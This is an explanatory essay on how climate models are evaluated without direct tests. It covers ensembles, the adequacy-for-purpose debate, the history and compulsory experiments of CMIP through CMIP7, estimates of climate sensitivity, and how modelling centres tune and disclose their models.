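# Model intercomparison, ensembles and institutional review of scientific models

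## Why a climate projection cannot be tested directly, and what stands in for a test

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Modelling centres run a few dozen highly detailed ones, and governments use the results to judge how far the planet may warm. No group has built a model good enough to trust on its own, so climate scientists compare different models. In an intercomparison project, many groups run the same experiment on different models and publish the output in a shared format. The main project for global climate is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which dates from the mid-1990s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews the published research for governments every five to seven years.

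All this effort makes up for the lack of a direct test of projections, the outputs that governments care about most. A projection is a conditional prediction of the climate that would follow if emissions took a certain course. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker reports in *Climate Science* (2024) that in 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that 2081–2100 would be 2.4 to 4.8 °C warmer than 1995–2014 under very high emissions, and 0.2 to 1.0 °C warmer under very low ones. Nobody can check either range before the end of the century, and governments have to act long before then.

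Waiting would not test most climate projections because, as Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation*, at most one of the assumed courses of emissions will come true. There is also only one Earth, and Edwards (2011) notes in *History of climate modeling* that it is too large and changes too slowly for experiments. Instruments have never recorded the conditions that matter, in which the air holds far more CO2 than today.

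Weather forecasts can be tested directly. A forecaster who predicts Tuesday's temperature learns the error on Tuesday, and after a few years has thousands of such errors, most of them from conditions like those of the next forecast. Climate models grew out of weather models and still share their basic techniques, but the good record of weather models doesn't show that climate models are reliable, because the tasks differ. A weather forecast gives the order in which conditions will unfold, and small errors in the starting data make it useless after a week or so. A climate projection gives statistics over decades, which can be accurate despite such errors. Parker locates the main uncertainty in how to represent the many processes that shape the response to added greenhouse gases. Much of that response takes years to develop, so a five-day forecast hardly tests it.

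A few old projections can now be partly checked against observations. In *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's latest physical science report, Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021) found past projections of global temperature broadly consistent with what followed, especially after correcting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. They rated the evidence for this as limited. The evidence also comes from older models and covers less warming than the projections in dispute.

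### What a climate model computes

A detailed model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* entry, atmospheric grid points are typically about 100 km apart, in about 50 layers, which gives about 2.5 million boxes. One part of the program, the dynamical core, uses the laws of fluid motion and the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between boxes. It then advances the simulated time by 10 to 30 minutes and repeats the calculation. Simulating a century at 20-minute intervals takes about 2.6 million steps. Scientists then extract averages and frequencies from the run and ignore the weather it produces for any particular day.

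Clouds form and rain falls at scales far smaller than a 100 km box. Modellers write a parameterisation for each such process, a simplified formula that estimates its overall effect from quantities the model does compute, such as the temperature and humidity of the box. They base these formulas partly on physics and partly on observations. Edwards considers parameterisation the hardest part of climate modelling and the source of much of the controversy.

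The crudest climate model of all fits on one line. Treat the Earth as a single point, and set the sunlight it absorbs equal to the heat it radiates:

$$\frac{S(1-\alpha)}{4} = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

Here $S$ is the incoming sunlight (about 1,361 watts per square metre), $\alpha$ is the fraction the planet reflects (about 0.3), $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $T$ is the surface temperature in kelvin, and $\varepsilon$ is a factor for how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.61, $T$ is 288 K, or 15 °C.

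A forcing is an imposed change in this energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the CO2 in the air produces a forcing of nearly 4 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by about 1.2 °C in the one-line model. The real planet responds more strongly because warming melts reflective ice, adds water vapour to the air and alters clouds, and each of these changes the balance again. Climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming caused by a doubling of CO2, including these feedbacks. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated it at 5 to 6 °C in 1896. Modern estimates are lower, but they still depend on models for the feedbacks, and those models use parameterisations to represent clouds.

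A scenario is an assumed future course of emissions and land use that modellers feed into the simulation. The 2021 IPCC report used a core set of five, ranging from CO2 emissions that double by 2050 to emissions that fall to net zero around then. Chen and colleagues state that the report did not assess how likely each one was. Internal variability means fluctuations in the climate that occur without any change in forcing, for instance through slow shifts in ocean circulation. A long climate simulation usually starts from a representative state of the planet, not from the observed state on a given date, so even a flawless model would not reproduce the order of warm and cool years. One can therefore ask only that the model and the record differ by no more than internal variability would explain. Since these fluctuations can hide or exaggerate a trend for a decade or more, a few years of mismatch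 are weak evidence for or against a model.

### Three kinds of ensemble

With no outcome to compare against, scientists run many simulations and study how they differ. The IPCC distinguishes three designs:

- A multi-model ensemble collects the results of different models run on the same experiment. CMIP produces these.
- An initial-condition ensemble repeats one model many times from minutely different starting states. The physics and the forcing stay the same, so the runs drift apart only through internal variability.
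- A perturbed-physics ensemble (or perturbed-parameter ensemble) also uses one model, but its makers systematically change one or more uncertain numbers inside the parameterisations. They can start an initial-condition ensemble from each setting.

Each ensemble design isolates a different source of uncertainty. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, describe multi-model ensembles as a way to explore uncertainty about what an adequate model structure would be, which varying one model's parameters cannot do. But every run in such an ensemble also contains internal variability, mixed in with the differences between models. The Canadian climate consortium Ouranos, in *Ensembles of climate simulations*, explains that researchers need large initial-condition ensembles to separate the two, and that better models or scenarios will never remove the variability.

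One graph in the 2021 IPCC report separates chance variation from differences between models, using projections of global temperature under a middle-of-the-road scenario. It shows 39 models from CMIP6, the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, and overlays on their average the scatter from 50 runs of a single Canadian model. The scatter indicates how far apart simulations would drift by chance alone, and the remaining spread among the 39 mostly comes from differences in how the models represent the climate. Neither quantity measures the models' error, because all 39 could be wrong in the same direction and the graph would look the same.

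### From "is it true?" to "is it adequate?"

Scientists who model groundwater faced the problem too, partly because regulators wanted assurance about the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. It had become routine to call such models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Verifying means establishing truth, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is independently known to be correct. An algorithm in a model's code may meet that standard, but the model as a whole is open because its inputs are incompletely measured, it loses all detail below the scale of its grid, and the observations behind it depend on assumptions of their own.

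Comparing a model with data cannot prove the model true. If the two disagree, something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the main idea or in any of the supporting assumptions. Agreement is in one way less informative, because differently built models can give the same output and two errors can cancel unnoticed. Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If someone promises to stay home and work when it rains, a visitor who finds them at home working cannot conclude that it is raining. On this account, a match does provide confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of the observations.

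Oreskes and colleagues accept that this logic applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it cannot by itself be used to distinguish a poor model from a good one. Their empirical evidence is more worrying. They cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or failed to anticipate a change in it. Five studies is a small sample, and global mean temperature may well be easier to predict than the water under one site. Still, users of climate projections have to worry about the same problem, that a model can fit the past well and then predict the future badly.

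On this view, no model can be certified as valid. Someone judging a model can still ask how well it did, on which data and compared with which other models, and can expect the modeller to say where the model stops corresponding to nature. Not everyone stopped speaking of validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists called it essential and others called it impossible.

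Parker objects even to calling a model "confirmed". Everybody knows from the outset that a climate model is false in many respects, so she sees little sense in becoming more confident in "the model". Calling a model confirmed also does harm, because a user who hears that a good match with temperature has confirmed it may then trust its results for rainfall. In *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017), she proposed testing hypotheses about models instead, especially the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

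Her 2020 paper defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method and their circumstances, so a very accurate model can still be inadequate if it is too slow to run as often as the work requires. A model whose ocean is a motionless slab is clearly inadequate for learning how ocean currents will change. A model can also be adequate for estimating some variables but not others. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but kept them for certain other quantities. Judging models by purpose can justify this selective use, which would look like cheating if the question were simply whether the models are true.

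The two accounts differ on errors that cancel each other out. Oreskes and colleagues see them as a hidden defect, while Parker holds that a predictive model may contain large errors and still be perfectly adequate, provided that they keep cancelling wherever people use it. A climate projection may not meet that condition, because errors that cancel in today's climate may not cancel in a warmer one. The climate scientist Reto Knutti, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants models to get their results through the correct processes, since scientists intend to use them in conditions where they haven't been tested.

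A model's adequacy can sometimes be tested directly. Someone who predicts a wind farm's output for tomorrow, for example, can check the prediction a day later. Where direct testing is impossible, Parker describes indirect tests, in which evaluators examine how the model is built and how it performs in other situations. Her example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists test such a model on releases of other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work for the reactor. Similarly, a climate model's success in reproducing the observed climate of the past century is only weak evidence for its projections, because the projected conditions are different.

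Parker admits that it remains unclear how much such evidence establishes. She discusses a study of water policy in the Rhine delta in which the researchers answered a list of questions about their model favourably and declared it adequate, without explaining why that list was enough. The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that scientists often rely on climate models to decide which past successes bear on the future, and so assume part of what they set out to show. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this approach can fail when the people who generate data and the people who use them are separate. She is writing about data sets, but climate modelling has a similar divide. CMIP makes its output free to all, so those who know a model's weaknesses may never learn what others are using it for. Touzé-Peiffer,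 Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, complain that many analysts now treat the models as black boxes.

### The tasks that replace the test

No indirect test is strong enough alone, so climate scientists rely on a chain of them:

1. Modelling groups agree on common experiments, so that differences in the output come from the models and not from the set-up.
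2. Each group tunes its model, adjusting uncertain parameters until the simulated climate looks realistic, and ideally reports what it adjusted and why.
3. Researchers compare the simulations with the observed past.
4. They combine the results of many models, with some allowance for those that share code or assumptions.
5. They use observations to narrow the range of projections, and discount models that other evidence contradicts.
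6. IPCC authors weigh the published findings, and outside experts and governments review their drafts.
7. The authors state the remaining uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.
8. Scientists answer critics who dispute the models or the use that others make of them.

People who want to prove AI systems safe face the same problem. Such a proof depends on a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. No proof can show that this description is accurate in an open world under conditions nobody has yet observed.

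## Setting the same experiment for every model

Two climate models may disagree about future warming because they represent clouds differently, or merely because one group assumed more CO2 than the other. An intercomparison project gives every group the same inputs and instructions to rule out the second explanation.

### From AMIP to CMIP6

Weather forecasters were comparing their models this way in the 1970s. Climate modellers made only scattered attempts before 1990, according to the history by Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues. An international committee then called for a systematic comparison and persuaded the US Department of Energy to provide the computers. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1990.

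AMIP tested models of the atmosphere without a simulated ocean. Every group simulated the years 1979–88 using the same sunlight, CO2, and observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. If a model then put the monsoon rains in the wrong place, a badly simulated Indian Ocean couldn't be the cause. By 1995, 31 groups had taken part, almost the whole field. The organisers also set up 26 diagnostic subprojects to analyse the output and find out why the models differed.

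An atmosphere model with a prescribed ocean can't show how the atmosphere and ocean respond to each other, which matters a great deal for warming over decades. CMIP1, in 1996, therefore tested how well coupled models, in which atmosphere, ocean and sea ice interact, simulated the present climate. CMIP2 followed in 1997 and tested how these models responded to CO2 rising by 1% a year. The IPCC needed such runs because it had had only four coupled models to compare in 1992. Storage was scarce, so groups submitted just a few quantities as monthly averages, which were too coarse for much of the analysis people wanted to do. In 1999, the organisers asked for many more quantities for CMIP2+, daily where possible. This meant a lot of extra work, and they received only 12 complete sets of output.

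The IPCC had commissioned 40 emissions scenarios for its 2001 report but approved them only in 2000, so most groups had time to run only two. To avoid the same problem, the organisers of CMIP3 built three scenarios into the project and planned it early enough for the 2007 report. They also opened the archive of more than 30 terabytes to any researcher or student in the world. Until then only a few modelling groups had seen the data.

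The open archive attracted people who study crops, water, energy and other subjects, and CMIP5 tried to serve them all with a longer list of experiments. (The organisers skipped the number 4 to match the IPCC's numbering.) The experiments used so much computing and staff time that they blocked other research at the modelling centres.

For CMIP6, the organisers kept a small compulsory core and endorsed 22 separate intercomparison projects, each run by its own community, and let centres choose among them. They put the scenarios among these optional projects. Scenarios matter to governments, but they combine so many assumptions that the results reveal little about how the climate works. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) report in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, the design paper for the next phase, that although the projects were optional,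 centres experienced the 22 requests as one enormous request and hurried to finish everything in time for the IPCC.

CMIP7 no longer endorses whole projects. About 40 projects now work at their own pace, and the organisers require one set of experiments and request a short list of optional ones for assessments.

### The compulsory experiments

A group that wants to take part must run a set of experiments called the DECK, for Diagnosis, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (German for "climate"). The organisers keep the set much the same from phase to phase so researchers can compare new models with old ones.

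| Experiment | What the modellers impose | Simulated years | What analysts learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run | Conditions of 1850, held constant | 400 or more | Drift and internal variability |
| Historical run | Changes in gases, aerosols, land use, volcanoes and sunlight, 1850–2021 | 172 | How well the model reproduces the recorded past |
| 1% run | CO2 rising by 1% a year | 150 | Warming while the forcing is still growing |
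| Abrupt quadrupling | CO2 at four times its 1850 level from the first day | 300 recommended | Climate sensitivity and feedbacks |
| AMIP run | Observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, 1979–2021 | 43 | Errors that arise in the atmosphere part of the model |
| Three fixed-sea-surface runs | An 1850 sea surface, combined with 1850 conditions, with human forcing as of 2021, or with quadrupled CO2 | 30 each | The size of the forcing itself |

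At these lengths, one model has to simulate more than 1,100 years before it starts on a single scenario.

The control run is the baseline for most of the other experiments. A newly assembled model drifts, sometimes for thousands of simulated years, until its deep ocean settles. Groups therefore run it for a long time beforehand, and CMIP7 does not prescribe how. Since some drift always remains, Dunne and colleagues recommend at least 100 years of control run before the other experiments branch off, so that analysts can tell drift from a response to forcing. Volcanic eruptions cool the planet, and a model that had settled without them would drift once the historical run introduced them. The control run therefore includes a constant volcanic haze equal to the average for 1850–2021.

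In the 1% run, CO2 grows by 1% a year and doubles after 70 years. Each doubling adds about the same forcing, so the forcing rises at a nearly constant rate. The warming when CO2 doubles is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the ocean is still taking up heat. Nobody expects emissions to follow this path, but the run is useful, mainly because modellers have used it since CMIP2.

For the historical run, a group can prescribe the CO2 concentration. A group with an Earth system model, which also simulates the carbon cycle, can instead prescribe emissions and have the model calculate how much CO2 stays in the air. CMIP7 encourages the second method, which is closer to the question governments ask because their policies control emissions. However, it adds a source of error, since the calculated concentration can be wrong. In CMIP6, the emissions-driven models' concentrations for 2014 ranged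 from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high, compared with a real concentration of just under 400.

The fixed-sea-surface runs became compulsory only in CMIP7. The same amount of CO2 produces different forcing in different models, because models calculate radiation differently and their clouds adjust differently within weeks. If modellers hold the sea surface at its 1850 temperature, the planet can hardly warm, so the difference in energy balance between the run with quadrupled CO2 and the run without it is a good measure of that model's forcing.

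### Estimating climate sensitivity from one run

A model may need several thousand simulated years to stop warming after a jump in CO2, and few centres can afford that. The abrupt-quadrupling run allows a shortcut. Let $N$ be the energy imbalance of the planet, meaning the heat it absorbs minus the heat it radiates to space, in watts per square metre. Then, approximately,

$$N = F + \lambda \, \Delta T$$

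where $F$ is the forcing, $\Delta T$ is the warming relative to the control run, and $\lambda$ is the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. In a stable climate $\lambda$ is negative, since a warmer planet loses more heat.

Each simulated year gives one value of $\Delta T$ and one of $N$. An analyst plots these points, with warming on the horizontal axis, and fits a straight line. The line meets the vertical axis at $F$ and has slope $\lambda$. Where it reaches $N = 0$, the planet is back in balance and warming has stopped.

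Take a model with $F = 7.4$ and $\lambda = -1.0$. At the moment of quadrupling, the imbalance is 7.4 watts per square metre. After 4 °C of warming it has fallen to 3.4. It reaches zero at

$$\Delta T = -\frac{F}{\lambda} = \frac{7.4}{1.0} = 7.4\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Modellers quadruple CO2 instead of doubling it because the larger response is easier to distinguish from internal variability. Quadrupling is two doublings, so if a model would eventually warm by 7.4 °C, the analyst halves that figure and reports a climate sensitivity of 3.7 °C.

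The halving assumes that the second doubling warms the planet as much as the first. That is only roughly true, and Dunne and colleagues note that the response to a doubling is sometimes very different from a scaled-down response to a quadrupling. The optional experiments therefore include an abrupt doubling.

The assumption of a straight line is less reliable. Parts of the ocean surface, such as around Antarctica and in the eastern Pacific, keep warming long after the rest. In most models the clouds change as these regions catch up, and each further degree of warming then reduces the imbalance by less. The plotted points bend away from the line, so a fit to the early years underestimates the sensitivity. Suppose that in the example $\lambda$ weakens from −1.0 to −0.8 once the planet has warmed by 5 °C. The remaining imbalance is 2.4, which takes another 3.0 °C to remove. The total warming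 is then 8.0 °C, and the sensitivity is 4.0 °C instead of 3.7 °C.

Earlier phases of CMIP asked for 150 years of this run, but the fast early warming takes up much of that time. CMIP7 recommends 300 years because the extra years fall in the period of slower warming, where the bend shows. Analysts still have to extrapolate, but less far.

A model with $F = 8.1$ and $\lambda = -1.1$ has almost the same sensitivity as the one above, but for different reasons. The fixed-sea-surface runs measure $F$ separately, so analysts can see whether two models agree because they respond alike or because a stronger forcing offsets a stronger heat loss. Even an accurate measurement of a model's sensitivity can be wrong for the Earth if the model simulates clouds incorrectly.

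### Common inputs and common outputs

Specialist teams prepare the forcing data that all the groups use. CMIP7 has ten historical datasets, including data on emissions, 43 greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting substances, volcanic eruptions, sunlight, and land use since the year 850. The historical run stops at 2021 because estimates of aerosol emissions after 2021 are too uncertain. In CMIP6 it stopped at 2014.

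A shared input file can also carry one error into many models. CMIP (2026) warned modelling groups in February that the ozone data for the historical run did not join up with those for the control run. Someone outside the team that made the data had noticed the jump and reported it on a public forum. The corrected file contained about 10% more ozone. CMIP's leaders asked groups that take ozone from a file to repeat their historical runs if they could, and four days later they revised part of their advice about the control run. In April, CMIP replaced emissions files for two scenarios in which all emissions from burning vegetation were zero. People found both mistakes by looking at the files. A comparison of model results might well have missed them, because models using the same file would share the error.

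For model output, the organisers start from 132 basic quantities and add others that researchers have requested. Scientific steering groups with 106 authors from 25 countries worked on the combined list. Before a modelling group can publish its output, it must register its model with a standard description of how it is built, and its files must pass an automatic format check. The files then go into a public archive hosted jointly by data centres around the world. If a group later finds an error, CMIP requires it to record the error publicly before withdrawing or replacing the data.

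These checks cover format and completeness, so a file can pass them all and still contain a very poor simulation. CMIP does not require models to meet a minimum standard of realism to take part, so users have to judge quality for themselves.

### The Assessment Fast Track, and where CMIP7 stands

The optional list, called the Assessment Fast Track, draws on the community projects for experiments that IPCC authors and other users are likely to need soon. A task team proposed a first selection in September 2023, and CMIP settled the list in March 2024 after two rounds of consultation. It includes the new emissions scenarios, the abrupt doubling of CO2, and a simulation of the warm period 127,000 years ago. It also includes historical runs with only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural forcing, which scientists use to work out what caused the warming so far. The design calls for three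 of each attribution run, which comes to more than 1,500 simulated years in total.

In May 2026, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Guest post* that they expected more than 30 modelling centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data, with the first arriving by summer and most of the rest by the end of the year. The schedule was already tight. Groups that use climate projections to project changes in crops, floods or ice sheets had asked for scenario results by July 2026. In its *2025-10-29 update* (2025), input4MIPs, the service that distributes the forcing data, promised the inputs for the two priority scenarios by January, but the last of them arrived in April. The archive's opening slipped from 11 May to early June.

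At the beginning of September, modelling groups were "just getting started" on the full simulations, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). By mid-November some results existed. *All things CMIP7* (2026), an online seminar held by the European ocean-modelling project EERIE, presented findings from data that groups had submitted or were about to submit, including some from the UK's Met Office. CLIVAR, an international research programme on climate and the ocean, has planned a three-day meeting for January 2027 to analyse whatever is available by then. For now, anyone who needs projections from a large set of models has to use CMIP6.

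### Objections to the method

Modelling centres do most of the work in CMIP, while much of the credit goes to people who publish analyses of the output. Dunne and colleagues concede this, but answer that CMIP7 requires few experiments and makes the rest optional, and that a permanent project office, set up in 2020, now handles much of the coordination. But the set of compulsory experiments has grown since CMIP6, and the recommended length of its abrupt CO2-quadrupling run has doubled. The 22 projects in CMIP6 were also optional, and centres still felt they had to run them. The teams that prepare the forcing data also lack secure funding.

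Running fewer models would save a great deal of computing. CMIP6 officially had more than 100, many of them closely related. The CMIP panel considered choosing models in advance but decided against it, mainly because nobody can know how a new model will respond until it has run the experiments. Even closely related models can respond very differently. CESM2 and NorESM2 have very similar atmosphere components, yet CESM2 had a climate sensitivity of 5.2 °C and a version of NorESM2 only 2.5 °C. The panel also argues that a model with an implausible sensitivity may simulate other things well. It prefers, for good scientific reasons, to let users select models once the results are in, but this does not reduce the computing needed.

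The IPCC's deadlines have caused trouble since the scenarios of 2000. CMIP7 tries to limit them to the Fast Track so that community projects can ignore them. People working on the Fast Track still face them, and CMIP cannot set a final timetable for that work until governments agree on one for the next IPCC report. Dingley and colleagues complain of having to work towards a moving deadline.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues' more basic complaint is that CMIP has made one kind of model dominant. Every major modelling group wants its newest and most comprehensive global model ready for each phase, which leaves less time for other tools. Simpler models may show more clearly which process causes what, and some scientists would rather put the effort into much finer grids. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues point out that ecologists and economists routinely use models of varying complexity.

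Dunne and colleagues agree that climate science needs many types of model, and that very fine grids may suit some questions about clouds better. They defend new runs of the big models on the grounds that seven more years of observations are now available to test them, the models include more processes, and questions about the carbon cycle require them. These reasons support running such models, but they don't address the complaint that the models get first claim on a centre's staff and computers. The compulsory experiments still require a full coupled model.

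To see how researchers use the archive, Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also examined 280 papers based on CMIP5 results, published between 2012 and 2018 in six leading journals. Of these, 125 explored future climate change, 86 compared simulations with observations, and 98 tried to interpret the model results (some papers did more than one). None of the 98 went into the details of the parameterisations. Typically, such a paper finds that models with more of one quantity also have more of another, but does not identify what in their code produces the link. AMIP's founders had hoped that comparison would show modellers what to fix. Few users of the open archive have helped to build the models they analyse, as analysts usually had in the early days.

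The count of 280 papers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The authors sorted the papers by title and abstract, call their classification partly subjective, and left out papers that analysed only one or two models, which is where detailed work on parameterisations is most likely to appear. They also mention exceptions, such as studies that compared the radiation codes of several models and examined the assumptions behind them as well as the results. Still, the gap is plausible, and CMIP's main remedy, the compulsory description of each model, is deliberately high-level. Users can learn from it which cloud scheme a model has, but it won't replace the experience of someone who has spent years adjusting that scheme.

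Some climate scientists would take routine projections out of CMIP. Dunne and colleagues cite papers by Schmidt, Jakob and Stevens, who argue in different ways that regular, sustained use of the models would serve assessments and users better than a research exercise every six or seven years. National weather services already have permanent staff who issue forecasts on a schedule. If climate projections were produced the same way, research groups could design experiments to answer scientific questions, and users would not have to wait for the next CMIP phase to get projections that start from recent data.

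The panel does not dispute the aim, but replies that no modelling centre, country or international body yet has the models and infrastructure to do the job, and that it designed parts of CMIP7 so that an operational service could take them over later. The forcing data are a likely place to start. CMIP held a workshop in October 2024 on producing them regularly, and plans to extend the historical datasets to 2025 while CMIP7 is still running. A harder choice would come later, because an operational service would want a few stable models that it can run on time, while CMIP's value as a check depends on many groups building models in different ways.

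## Tuning a model and disclosing how it was done

Before starting the compulsory experiments, a group has to tune its model. The developers adjust those numbers in the parameterisations that nobody can measure directly, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the air around it, until the results come acceptably close to chosen targets. The most pressing reason is that an untuned model's energy budget would probably not balance.

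### What an imbalance of one watt does

The Earth receives an average of about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, estimate that clouds cool the planet by a net 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts. A 5% error in this cooling therefore changes a model's energy budget by 1 watt per square metre.

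Suppose a control run starts with the planet absorbing 1 watt per square metre too much. Over a year, that adds 31.5 million joules per square metre. The top 100 metres of the ocean, averaged over the whole surface of the planet, need about 290 million joules per square metre to warm by 1 °C. If all the heat stayed in that layer, the first year's drift would be

$$\frac{31.5}{290} \approx 0.11\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

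The drift slows as the warmer surface radiates more heat. If each degree of warming reduces the imbalance by 1 watt per square metre (a $\lambda$ of −1.0), the drift stops at 1 °C. For the models that Hourdin and colleagues discuss, $\lambda$ ranges from −0.6 to −1.8, so the final error ranges from 1.7 to 0.6 °C. The deep ocean takes up part of the heat, so the final part of the drift takes centuries. The observed warming of the 20th century was only about 0.7 °C, which would be hard to detect in a run that drifts this much.

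Early modelling groups fixed the problem by artificially adding or removing heat and fresh water at the sea surface. Most groups now adjust the clouds instead. This can also hide an error, although it looks more respectable. For example, a group may balance the energy budget by making one type of cloud too reflective to make up for having too little of another.

### From the first targets to a frozen model

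Nearly all groups want a realistic global temperature and a balanced energy budget. Their other targets depend on what they need the model for. For example, an Australian group adopted a British atmosphere model and changed it to reduce errors in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere that affect Australian forecasts, accepting worse results elsewhere.

Modellers next choose which parameters to adjust. They look for ones that are poorly known and strongly affect the target. A common choice is the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, there is less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers can adjust the fall speed to bring both flows close to the satellite measurements.

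Hourdin and colleagues distinguish three levels of tuning. Developers first adjust a single parameterisation, often in a version of the model that simulates one vertical column of air, and compare it with a much finer simulation of the same clouds. They then tune whole components separately. The atmosphere team prescribes observed sea surface temperatures and runs the model for a few years, while the ocean team prescribes winds and rain. Finally, they couple the components and usually find new errors, because each component now receives the other's flawed output instead of observations. They adjust the model again until the drift is small, then stop changing it. At the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), developers tune again if the remaining energy imbalance exceeds 0.1 to 0.2 watts per square metre.

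The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg was among the first to publish such a sequence, in *Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012). The blog post *Models On and Off the Catwalk* (Science of Doom, 2014) quotes the final steps. The team first weakened the drag that mountains exert on the wind, which improved the winds and the Arctic sea ice. It then doubled the rate at which water in convective clouds turns to rain, to bring the outgoing heat closer to satellite data. The coupled model was too warm, so the team made low clouds more reflective, mainly by raising one factor from 0.70 to 0.77. Finally, it changed a parameter for ice growth to increase the volume of Arctic sea ice from 18,000 to 22,000 cubic kilometres.

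Other tuning choices would have been just as defensible. The team built three plausible alternatives and found that they changed the climate sensitivity less than expected. This was reassuring, but the institute soon discovered that the result held only for this version of the model.

Tuning cannot remove every error. Many models produce a spurious second band of tropical rain in the Pacific, whatever values their developers choose. Tuning can also make a model harder to improve. If developers have tuned a model around a faulty cloud scheme, replacing the scheme with a better one may make the results worse until they retune everything else.

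### Which centres aim for the observed warming

Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters. The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of them. They disagreed much more about the warming since the 19th century, which 35% rated very important or decisive and 30% did not consider at all during development. Most of the groups were interested enough in tuning to attend a workshop on it, so the poll may overstate how acceptable the practice is.

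The published poll results did not list what each respondent did, but *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) provides such a list for the United States.

| Centre | Was the observed warming a target? | Related choices |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Partly: a run under present conditions had to be warmer than one under 1850 conditions | Adjusted the cooling from aerosols (airborne particles) if it looked inconsistent with past warming |
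| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) | No | Set the ratio of forcing to sensitivity by reference to an older model that had simulated past warming fairly well |
| NASA Goddard Institute | No | Fixed the aerosol effect on clouds in advance in some versions |
| NASA Global Modeling and Assimilation Office | No | Tuned partly on short forecasts |
| NCAR | A condition for accepting an earlier model, but not an explicit target | Limited the cooling from aerosols |
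| National Centers for Environmental Prediction | No | Tuned on daily and seasonal forecasts |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that none of the six centres tuned directly to the temperature trend. That is accurate, but the right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. GFDL never fitted its model to the temperature record, but the record still influenced the model through the ratio. (The method didn't work very well, since the finished model warmed less than the real world, while its predecessor had warmed more.) Developers also know roughly how much the planet has warmed, and can stop adjusting when a run looks right. A centre's plain "no" when asked whether it used the record therefore doesn't rule out indirect influence.

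### How the Max Planck Institute lowered its model's sensitivity

The institute later openly tuned its model to match past warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) report in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* that its programmers corrected several errors in 2013 in how the atmosphere model conserved energy and treated partial cloud cover. Nobody wanted to undo the corrections, but the model's climate sensitivity had doubled, from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. In the corrected model, low clouds over the tropical oceans disappeared quickly as the water warmed, so the planet reflected less sunlight and warmed further.

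The previous version had already warmed more than the real world since the 19th century. A version twice as sensitive would have done much worse, so the team decided to reduce the sensitivity. It aimed for 3 °C and discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say these numbers came from the team's experience and not from a careful calculation.

Measuring sensitivity in the usual way takes weeks or months for each version, because the ocean has to settle before anyone can quadruple the CO2. The team used a shortcut. It ran the atmosphere model twice for ten years, once with observed sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer everywhere. The change in the energy imbalance, divided by 4, gave an estimate of $\lambda$. Assuming that the forcing from CO2 had not changed, the team could scale the known sensitivity of the old model:

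$$\text{new sensitivity} \approx 3.5\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}}}{\lambda_{\text{new}}}$$

In the corrected model $\lambda$ was about half as large as before, hence the 7 °C. Both runs could finish overnight.

The most effective remedy was to make shallow clouds mix more strongly with the surrounding air, and the team at first raised the mixing rate tenfold. Stronger mixing moistens the air between about 1 and 3 km, where new cloud layers can form. As the climate warms, increases in cloud there partly offset the losses lower down. Other adjustments then pushed the sensitivity back up, to 4.8 °C in a full run of the coupled model. The next version had too little rain over tropical land and sea ice that was too thin. After further compromises, and a change that encouraged low cloud under layers of warmer air, the team reached a sensitivity of 2.8 °C.

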